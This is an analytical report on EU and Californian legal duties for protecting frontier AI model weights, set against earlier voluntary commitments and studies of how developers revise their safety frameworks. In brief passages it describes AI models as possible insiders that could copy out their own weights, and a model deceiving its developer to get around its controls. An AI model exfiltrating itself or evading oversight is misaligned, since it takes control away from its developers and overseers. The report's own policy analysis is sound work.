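# Whether Legal Duties Changed How Frontier AI Developers Protect Their Model Weights: The Evidence

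## What the laws require for model weights, and since when

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers store them in files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model. Weight security means the measures that stop outsiders, a developer's own staff or an AI system from copying or altering the weights.

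Two laws now cover how developers protect model weights. Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models against theft and intrusion. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they secure their weights and to follow what they publish.

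Both laws built on existing practice. In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily made it industry practice to publish safety frameworks, their policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial full-text copy of the statute). A safeguard at one of these companies today may therefore come from the law, an earlier promise, competition or a scare over an intrusion. Telling these causes apart requires knowing what each law demanded and from what date.

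### What a thief gains, and which thieves matter

When people use a model through its developer's website, the developer can filter inputs and outputs, limit use, and close accounts. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other hardware without those controls. The thief can also remove the model's trained refusals of dangerous requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. The developer cannot recall the stolen copy. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, therefore lists vulnerability to model theft and vulnerability to the removal of guardrails among the sources of systemic risk.

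A legal duty to protect model weights is more workable than one to protect developers' other valuable secrets, such as the research ideas behind a model. Weights form a single digital artefact, whose copies a company can count and secure. Research ideas are harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that they exist in source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a short conversation can be enough to pass some of them on.

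The usual yardstick comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, published by the same American research institute. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights, sorts attackers by operational capacity, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to the strongest kind of attacker that a developer's defences should withstand.

| Level | Attacker that the defences should withstand |
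|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals who strike where they see an opportunity |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

The largest jump is between SL3 and SL4, where the attacker changes from a criminal group to a state. At SL5, the top of the scale, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes attackers with state infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, described SL5 as the level at which the company is a nation state's priority target.

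The scale rates security by whether a given attacker would fail. Nevo and colleagues recommended protections for each level but called them preliminary and only roughly sufficient. A claim to have reached SL3 is therefore a judgement about what criminals could do, and outsiders have little to check it against.

### Article 55 and the code of practice

The European duty is in Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who drafted the security rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under them. They also warned that, unless the Commission acted, the compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

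Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection for models in this class and their physical infrastructure. The Act does not define "adequate", and the Article does not specify how well a company must protect its weights or against whom.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills much of that gap. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Of its three chapters, only the one on safety and security deals with weights. Signing is voluntary. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, although the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that does not sign is still fully subject to Article 55 and has to show compliance some other way.

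Commitment 6 of the safety and security chapter repeats the Act's phrase "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" and adds that the protection must keep the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft at an acceptable level throughout the model's life, including before launch. The duty ends only when the developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them, so it still covers a model that millions of people use through a website.

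A signatory first writes a "Security Goal", which names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects. It must also take into account what the signatory's models can do now and what they will probably be able to do. State attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, must be included only if the signatory expects them to target its weights, and the signatory makes that judgement in the first instance.

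It then has to put in place measures that meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4 of the chapter. For unreleased weights the appendix is quite detailed:

- The signatory keeps a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights, with alerts if someone copies them to a device outside its management.
- It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, with at least 256-bit security and with the keys on a dedicated security chip, and it decrypts them only into memory that does not persist.
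- Where appropriate, it processes them inside trusted execution environments, which are areas of hardware that shield data from the rest of the machine even while a program is using it.
- It admits only necessary staff to data centres, and at least every six months it checks which people and which software may reach the weights.
- It hardens the interfaces that touch the weights, for instance by capping how fast data can leave. The weights of a large model take up a great deal of storage, so a cap can turn a quick theft into a slow one that somebody may notice.

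One part of the appendix covers insider threats. It requires signatories to run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might get, access to the weights, train staff to recognise insider threats, and periodically test the integrity of their personnel. The drafters also counted models as possible insiders, so signatories must run them in sandboxes, closed environments from which a model cannot copy out its own weights.

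Appendix 4 calls for regular independent security reviews only where "internal expertise is inadequate", and then only as appropriate to the risk. A large developer with a strong security department could reasonably conclude that it needs none. Other forms of testing, such as hiring attackers to probe the company's own systems (red-teaming) and rewarding outsiders who report flaws, are also called for only "as appropriate". A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change to the AI Office, the Commission's department for enforcing the Act. It may also phase measures in as its models become more capable.

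The only exemption from Commitment 6 is for models whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, since a thief gains little from stealing something worse than what is free. A model that equals the best downloadable one is still covered. Whenever somebody publishes the weights of a stronger model, every signatory's weaker models automatically become exempt.

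Commitment 6 contains no test for comparing capabilities, so it is unclear whether the exemption covers a model that lags overall but leads in one dangerous skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities. The exemption comes from the Code, and Article 55 itself contains none. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, but a company outside the Code cannot simply assume that the exemption applies.

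### The level that dropped out of the draft

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) proposed a firmer commitment than the final text did four months later. CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the draft to 11 March 2025. Under its Commitment II.7, signatories would have promised to stop "well-resourced and motivated non-state-level adversaries", including insiders, and "to meet at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". They would also have promised to reach higher goals, such as SL4 and SL5. At least on paper, this would have given European regulators a minimum security level to hold a company to.

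The final Commitment 6 names no RAND security level. Measure 7.3 still cites the RAND report, but only as an example of guidance. Under that measure, a signatory must describe to the AI Office how far its protections align with international standards or such guidance. A developer could tell the AI Office that its protections fall short of SL3 and still argue that it meets its own Security Goal.

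Besides removing a number, the revision replaced the draft's call for "state-of-the-art" security with "adequate", the Act's own word. The draft also covered "associated assets", meaning algorithmic insights, training data and training code, while Commitment 6 covers models and their physical infrastructure. But the final text is broader in protecting the model over its whole lifecycle and in listing unauthorised release as a risk alongside theft.

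How much this weakens the duty is debatable. Every Security Goal must mention non-state outsiders and insiders, who are roughly the SL3 attackers, and a company that implemented all of Appendix 4 would have much of the defence needed against them. But the final text omits the phrase "well-resourced and motivated", which specified how strong those attackers are. A goal that covers only criminals with modest resources would satisfy Measure 6.1 as written, and the AI Office would have to challenge it under the general requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable. The chairs of the drafting groups wrote that the final round involved difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, but they did not connect either to the security text.

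### SB 53

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the European threshold. A developer of such a model is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents. The duties that concern weights apply to the large developers.

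A large frontier developer must write, publish on its website, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. The seventh is its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The statute does not set a minimum level of security, list specific measures or require the developer to say which attackers it is defending against. Another subject is how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. This could provide an outside benchmark, but the company chooses which standards to use.

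If a large developer fails to comply with its own published framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same ceiling applies to a missing or deficient document, an unreported incident, and a materially false or misleading statement about how the company implements its framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. For the largest developers the sum is negligible, and the lawsuit and publicity are probably the greater threat.

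A developer must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a "material modification" it must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The statute does not define "material", and it does not prevent a developer from weakening its security commitments as long as it publishes its justification on time. The European Code similarly requires signatories to keep a changelog of how and why each version of their framework differs from the last, but they must provide it to the AI Office.

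Developers may also redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Redactions are easiest to justify in the part of a framework that covers security practices, because a detailed description of those practices helps attackers.

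A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but unauthorised access to weights or their theft counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Theft of a company's best model would not, by itself, trigger a report. Other parts of the definition could still cover some cases. Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass is reportable, and the statute's definition of such a risk includes more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, such as an AI-run cyberattack without human supervision. A theft that led to such an incident would therefore qualify even if nobody was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls would also qualify if this showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

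The whistleblower part of SB 53, in the state's Labor Code, uses a wider definition that also covers theft of weights that damages property or causes its loss. This definition helps determine which employees are protected when they speak up, but it does not change the company's own duty to report. The European Code has a much lower threshold for reporting. Under Measure 9.3, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The measure expressly includes theft of weights, whether by a person or by the model itself, and does not require that anyone be harmed.

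### Securing weights and disclosing how

A duty to secure requires a company to make its weights harder to steal, while a duty to disclose requires it to tell someone how it protects them. A company can meet either duty without the other, by guarding its weights closely and saying nothing or by publishing a candid description of weak defences.

The European law requires developers to secure their models and to disclose their protections to the regulator. By the time a signatory places a model on the market, it must give the AI Office a report describing its Security Goal, all its protections and how they meet the goal, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late, and the interim version need not include the security description. The public sees much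 less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "as necessary".

SB 53 directly requires developers to disclose how they protect model weights. It requires them to secure the weights only indirectly, by obliging them to comply with their own published frameworks. Supporters can point out that this makes voluntary promises enforceable without the state having to work out what good security looks like. But it also gives developers a reason to be vague, because each specific protection they describe is another commitment they could breach, while a vague paragraph satisfies the seventh required subject, weight security, at little legal risk.

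The two approaches also leave different evidence. A European signatory could overhaul its security to satisfy Article 55 without the public knowing, because the AI Office holds the evidence. In California, a developer could thoroughly rewrite its framework without changing the security of its data centres.

### Who is bound, and from when

| Date | Event | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code, and companies can sign | Companies that choose to sign |
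| 2 August 2025 | Article 55 begins to apply | Providers of models with systemic risk, signatories or not; models already on the market get a transition period |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Nobody yet |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Large frontier developers for the framework; all frontier developers for incident reports |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the EU duties and impose fines | The same providers as on 2 August 2025 |

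The European duty existed for a full year before the Commission had the power to punish a breach. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the end of that year. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August. A company that acts only when it can be fined would have had little reason to change anything before that summer, while one that meant to keep the commitments it signed would have started a year earlier.

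Under the Act as adopted, models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so one company can have some models under the full duty and others not yet. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) cites experts who say that interpreting any enforcement action requires knowing the model's release date and type, not just its developer. SB 53 has no transition period for older models. It does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government.

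Most of the large Western developers signed the Code. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms that the safety and security chapter is unlikely to affect, because it covers only models with systemic risk. An earlier copy of the list had 28 names. Eight of those, all minor companies, are no longer listed, and one small firm has joined.

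xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed the safety and security chapter and nothing else. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) carried its announcement on 31 July 2025, two days before the duties began. On weights xAI therefore stands where OpenAI and Google do, and it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

Meta refused the whole Code. According to TechInformed, it had called the text too restrictive and said it set Europe "down the wrong path". No Chinese developer appears on either copy of the list, though that does not show that any were asked and declined. Meta and the Chinese developers owe the same protection as signatories under Article 55 if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, but none has promised to write a Security Goal or to work through Appendix 4. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed,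 initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, which would give a company a reason to sign even if it did not plan to change how it guards its weights.

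## What developers had promised and done before the duties applied

When Article 55 began to apply in August 2025, the largest developers had been making promises about model weights for two years. Protection can be credited to a law only if it was not already in place or if companies would otherwise have dropped it. The baseline is therefore what the companies had promised by August 2025 and what they had shown they were doing.

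### The promises

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The third commitment covered unreleased model weights. Companies would limit access to "those whose job function requires it", run a "robust insider threat detection program", and store and work with the weights "in an appropriately secure environment" (quoted in Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

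The first version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not cover companies that trailed the leaders. The September version applied to any model stronger than the company's own best. Neither version included penalties or a way to check compliance. The companies said they intended to keep the 2023 commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, and Article 55 and SB 53 are arguably such regulations.

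In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul. Nine had already made the White House commitments. The other seven included xAI, the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary texts, puts the number of signatories at 20 and lists security measures, including protection of weights, among the contents of the Seoul text.

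Seoul's larger contribution was each signatory's promise to write and publish a safety framework. The White House commitments had used the same wording on weight security for every company, whereas a framework let each company write its own. In a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) listed at least 12 companies with frameworks, more than half of which were announced that year. Six of the original Seoul signatories were not on the list, including Mistral AI, IBM and Zhipu.

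Under these frameworks, a developer typically names a dangerous capability in advance and promises stronger safeguards, including for the weights, once a model reaches it. Anthropic's 2023 policy attached a security standard to each capability level, and its standard for ordinary models already included an insider risk programme. Anthropic first applied the next standard up, ASL-3, in May 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reported stronger protections for new models in 2025, including stronger security. Their reason, which was unrelated to any legal deadline, was that their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

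The frameworks were weak as promises, though. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. On risk treatment, the group of criteria that includes measures against the theft of weights, the median was 21 per cent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on each of those criteria would have scored 54 per cent.

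Much of the shortfall came from wording. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and they tended to promise future safeguards without saying what these would be. The scores are only a rough guide to July 2025, because the study came out after SB 53 became law and may cover later revisions. They also measure what a company wrote, which may differ from what it did.

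### How well companies kept the 2023 promise

To find out what companies had done, Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 companies on every one. They accepted only information that a company had itself published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on about 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

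Three of the indicators concerned weights. The Code later covered the same ground in more detail:

| What the 2023 commitment asked for | Companies with published evidence at the end of 2024 | Nearest requirement in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| A secure environment for storing and using the weights | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Encryption, a register of devices that hold weights, hardened interfaces |
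| Access only for staff who need it | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | A check at least every six months on which people and software can reach the weights |
| A programme to detect insider threats | Anthropic | Background checks, staff training, tests of staff integrity |

OpenAI, for instance, had described secure research environments and an internal service called AccessManager, which controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic had written about two-party controls, under which nobody can carry out a sensitive action alone. Microsoft said it logged access requests to spot unusual ones.

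No company had published evidence on all three indicators. The average score for weight security is 17 per cent in the abstract and 23 per cent in the tables. The difference comes entirely from Palantir. It has full marks by default in the tables, because the researchers did not regard it as a frontier developer, but zero in the abstract. Without the default marks, the 16 companies earned 8 of a possible 48 points, and all 8 went to five companies.

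On either figure, companies scored lowest on weight security among the eight commitments. They averaged 34 per cent on the next lowest, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and 53 per cent across all 30 indicators. Bengio and colleagues repeated the result in their update, writing that companies had shown the lowest commitment to weight security.

The scores don't support wording that strong. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have good security reasons for not disclosing how it protects its weights. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero could still have protected its weights very well.

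The criteria were also strict. Companies received no points for general cybersecurity practices unless they linked them to weights. Cohere limited access to its cloud infrastructure to employees who needed it and still scored zero. IBM and Nvidia sold relevant security services but had not clearly said that they used them on their own models. Even Anthropic did not get the point for access control, because it described tools for managing access in its policy but did not say that they restricted access to weights. A more lenient scorer would have given a higher average score but probably ranked the companies in much the same order.

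The zeros for Meta and Stability AI are easier to explain, because both companies had made the weights of their main models available for download and so had little reason to guard them. Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats, but the researchers found no evidence that it had acted on this.

The six companies with the highest overall scores were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers. They also earned all eight of the points on weights that rested on evidence. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent across all commitments, against 45 per cent for those that signed in September. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing business practices were closer to the commitments.

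If they are right, it is hard to tell what the 2023 commitments caused, just as it is with the laws. A company that signed early and scored well may have been doing most of what it promised anyway. Wang and colleagues recommended that signatories report after six months on what they had done, partly so that outsiders could tell whether the promise had changed anything. The 2023 commitments had no such requirement, and the scores don't measure what the companies would have done without the commitments.

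### Practice that became law

California's legislature acknowledged the overlap between law and practice in SB 53's finding on published frameworks. For the European Code, the most direct evidence is *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published on 11 July, the day after the final Code. The paper covers the 16 commitments in the safety and security section of the Code's third draft. For each measure, it collects passages on the same subject from the frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies.

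Stelling, Yang and colleagues found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. This is good evidence that the measures were not new to the industry, but weaker evidence that companies already complied with them. A passage can be relevant to a measure without meeting it, and the researchers say that their comparison does not indicate legal compliance. The sample included more than a dozen companies, so even where five had published something relevant to a measure, at least eight others could have published nothing on it. CSIS cites the comparison as a sign of coherence between countries and describes its result as "a great deal of alignment", which is a generous reading.

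The result also covers the whole section, and weight security was only one of the 16 commitments. The scores for the White House commitments are more precise on weight security. By the end of 2024, each of the three broad elements had a public precedent, but only Anthropic had set one for insider threats, a subject on which the Code is quite demanding.

Appendix 4 of the Code also contains measures far more specific than anything in the 2023 text, such as rules on encryption keys and on how fast data can leave. Wang and colleagues had no reason to look for these measures, and some companies may have used them without saying so. If the Code changed anything at the leading companies, it more likely changed technical details like these than the broad idea of protecting weights.

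CSIS suggests the overlap arose because, among the American state bills it compared, the modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law and the heaviest failed. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 gained a duty to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 but lost it before passing. New York's RAISE Act lost a similar duty before it was signed. Illinois's S.B. 315 is an exception, since it kept compulsory outside evaluation and was still approved.

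Protecting weights was never among the contested provisions. CSIS found security measures in every text it compared except Anthropic's proposal for legislation, and called the omission surprising. Anthropic evidently had practices it could have described, since its weight security was among the best documented in the scoring by Wang and colleagues, but a company may not want the law to require everything it does.

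The laws may therefore largely have required what the leading companies were already doing or had promised to do. Any effect should be largest at companies that had done or published least. Among the companies scored on the White House commitments, Meta is the clearest example, though it refused the Code, so it may respond to the law differently. Mistral AI is also an example, because it signed in both Seoul and Brussels but was not on the November 2025 list of companies with frameworks. xAI falls in between. It never made the White House commitments, but it signed in Seoul, published a framework and accepted the Code's safety and security chapter.

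The duties may not apply to many of the other low scorers, so those companies are poor places to look for an effect. Article 55 would apply to Adobe or Salesforce only if they developed a model above the European threshold, and the Californian threshold is higher still. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above the Californian threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about 15 between the two thresholds. The count is probably too low, because developers seldom publish how much computation they used, but it suggests that the duties cover few of the low scorers.

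A laggard's improvement is also hard to measure. A company that had said nothing about weight security can catch up with its peers on paper by writing a few paragraphs. A leading company could benefit from the law without visibly changing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues found cases in which companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. If a duty prevents a company from doing this, comparing its documents before and after would show no effect.

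### Steps taken in expectation of the law

Companies can also change their practices before a duty applies because they expect it, which is known as anticipatory compliance. Developers had plenty of warning. The EU adopted the AI Act, with its cybersecurity duty for the most capable models, in 2024, and drafting of the Code began later that year. The third draft, which named RAND's SL3 as a minimum, came out almost five months before the duty took effect. In California, SB 1047, which also contained security measures, reached the governor a year before SB 53 became law.

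Some of the "voluntary" steps of 2025 may therefore have been early responses to legislation. The many new frameworks published that year are the obvious candidates, but their dates alone can't show that legislation prompted them, because the timing also fits at least two other explanations. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish frameworks anyway, and models were reaching capabilities that older frameworks had named as triggers for more protection.

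Influence probably ran in both directions, since the drafters borrowed from company frameworks while the companies were reading the drafts. CSIS calls the process coevolution. Between late 2023 and 2025, a handful of companies gave their views on all of these texts, and many of the same experts and civil society groups worked on them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, supported SB 1047 and then led the Code's group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani, one of the four researchers who scored the White House commitments, was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that California's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

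This also affects the evidence for codification. The comparison by Stelling, Yang and colleagues used documents that were public by mid-2025, and companies published some of them while the Code was being drafted. A passage that looks like an industry precedent for the Code could therefore be a company's response to an earlier draft.

This doubt applies less to earlier steps. The White House commitments of July 2023 came before the EU had settled its rules for general-purpose models, and Anthropic's policy of linking security to capability also dates from that year. But regulation was already a real prospect in 2023. According to CSIS, OpenAI was openly calling for the licensing of powerful models, and the EU was hurrying to adapt its draft Act to generative AI.

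No starting date gives a clean baseline, and the choice affects the answer. A comparison that starts in August 2025 treats everything companies did earlier as voluntary, so it would understate the law's effect if they had prepared in advance. Starting in 2023 would capture that preparation, but it would also credit the law with changes caused by two years of stronger models, more determined attackers and pressure from rivals. The scores from the end of 2024 are a reasonable compromise because they predate the draft that named SL3. However, they record what companies had published, and the same companies now have a duty to publish more.

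## Changes in the text of published frameworks

Safety frameworks are public, and both laws now regulate how developers revise them. If the duties changed what companies promise about their weights, comparing older and newer versions should show it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an overview by a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025. Seven of them have published at least two versions.

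### How Zhu counted the changes

In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how much of this change readers could learn about from the developers themselves. Zhu collected all 43 public versions of the twelve frameworks, along with anything the companies had published to explain their revisions, and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions: four from xAI, two each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver.

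Zhu counted commitments, meaning any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may". Plain statements of current practice counted as the strongest kind. The twelve pairs contained 710 commitments. For each one, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept it, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it, moved it to another document or a non-binding section, or newly added it. A commitment strengthened in one respect and weakened in another counted as weakened.

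A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company must disclose, or what follows from a test result. Rewording at the same strength is not material. Dropping an item from a list introduced by "including" is material because such a list defines what the commitment covers, but dropping one from a list of examples is not.

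Zhu then checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision, which could be a changelog, a marked-up copy or a blog post. A change is announced if someone reading only that account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but leaves out the direction or the substance. It is silent if the account names neither the commitment nor its group. The strict rate counts both silent and partially announced changes, and the lenient rate counts only silent ones.

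xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the rates rest on the other eight, which contain 392 material changes. On the strict reading 252 of them, or 64 per cent, were silent. On the lenient reading 118 were, or 30 per cent. In the 134 cases between the two figures, a company mentioned the kind of commitment that had changed and left its readers to find out how. The rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu counted whole sections in place of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20.

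Zhu also found that 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. That figure leaves out 173 commitments that the later versions added. With those included, the share falls to a little under half of all material changes. The additions matter here because a new legal duty would probably show up as one. But they are unevenly spread, and 57 of them are in Meta's 2026 revision.

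Developers were less open about loosening a commitment than about tightening one. On the strict reading, which counts partially announced changes as silent, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, against 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, which does not, the rates are nearly equal, at about 33 and 30 per cent. In the partially announced weakenings, companies mentioned the subject but not that they had relaxed the commitment. Zhu does not infer intent, since changelog writers may simply be keener to describe what they have added.

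A model from Anthropic's Claude family made the first pass at coding the 710 rows. Zhu, the only human coder, decided 244 of them individually and accepted the model's coding of the rest after checking a sample of 45. The same model then repeated the coding three times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 rows on which any run disagreed with the earlier result. Two other Claude models separately coded a sample of 50 rows. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and what kind of change it was. Their agreement with Zhu on whether the company had announced the change was about 0.6, on a scale where 0.667 is the usual minimum even for tentative conclusions.

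These checks moved the lenient rate from 53 to 30 per cent, but the strict rate only from 67 to 64. The strict rate and the share of weakenings are therefore the more robust results. Anthropic makes the models, which is a little awkward because its own policy supplied 165 of the 392 changes behind the rates. Zhu has released the coding sheet and the documents, so others can repeat the work.

Zhu argues that a sentence about a whole class of commitments can satisfy both SB 53's requirement for a justification and the Code's requirement for a changelog. On the strict reading, itemised changelogs left 61 per cent of changes undisclosed and prose accounts 70 per cent, but with only eight pairs this difference could be due to chance. Only full marked-up copies did clearly better. Anthropic publishes these for five of its revisions, but not for the largest. In the one revision that Zhu traced,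 the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the changelog and version history alone did not identify two of them. Zhu therefore proposes that the law require a list of every material change and its direction.

### Security commitments

The study's material changes include 34 to security commitments, about 7 per cent of the total. Five of these are in xAI's revisions, for which there is no account of the changes to compare. Developers left 55 per cent of the other 29 unannounced on the strict reading and 24 per cent on the lenient one. With so few cases, the uncertainty range for the strict rate is 38 to 72 per cent, so developers may have been no better at announcing security changes than other changes.

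Zhu does not report the direction of change for security alone. The 75 per cent figure covers every kind of commitment, so it does not show that promises about weights became weaker. Readers could work out the direction of the 34 changes from the released coding sheet, but the result would omit two of the changes most relevant to weights, because each commitment belongs to only one category. Zhu put Anthropic's promise of security audits under third-party involvement, and its promise to delete weights under the consequences of test results.

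The counts therefore cannot show whether the laws changed what companies promise about protecting their weights. Answering that question requires a closer reading of the passages, starting with the documents that companies wrote to comply with the laws.

### Documents written for the laws

Anthropic and OpenAI kept their voluntary frameworks and each wrote a separate compliance framework. xAI rewrote the only framework it had.

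Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), no other major AI company had yet set out a plan for complying with the law. Anthropic said the new document would cover compliance with SB 53 and other regulation, while its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework since 2023, would continue to describe what it considers best practice. The compliance framework covers how the company protects its weights, and Anthropic described much of the content as an evolution of what it had done for years.

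In version 2 of its framework, from July 2026, Anthropic writes that its security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed" (quoted in Zhu). SB 53 asks for this kind of description of a company's approach. Anthropic had described specific measures well before SB 53 existed. In a May 2025 report on its stronger security standard, it listed limits on how much data can leave its systems, control over the software on staff devices, and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. These measures were meant to protect weights against attackers who do not work for a state. The final Code, which also calls for limits on outgoing data, appeared two months later.

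Anthropic's compliance framework has its own changelog, which describes four versions. The entries concern risk thresholds and terminology, and none mentions security. Readers cannot confirm that the security text stayed the same, because Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions from the site that hosts the document. Anthropic also commits to publishing a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. SB 53 requires the justifications and the deadline, but not a changelog.

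OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The company describes it as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several frontier AI laws. In California it is the frontier AI framework that SB 53 requires, while in Europe it is only the public summary of the framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office as a signatory. OpenAI still uses its voluntary Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practice goes beyond the law.

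In the security section, OpenAI states that it encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit and monitors them continuously. Access requires multi-factor authentication and approval by several people, and is logged in detail. Only authorised staff can reach the weights through software interfaces, and only at a limited rate. The company screens and trains employees and contractors, watches for unusual activity, and runs its models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections.

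OpenAI addresses each subject in the Code's Appendix 4 but leaves out the details that make the appendix demanding, such as the register of every device that holds the weights, the minimum encryption strength, and the check of access rights at least every six months. On the last point, OpenAI writes only that it regularly reviews access controls. It also does not name the attackers its defences are meant to stop, so the public cannot tell what its Security Goal is.

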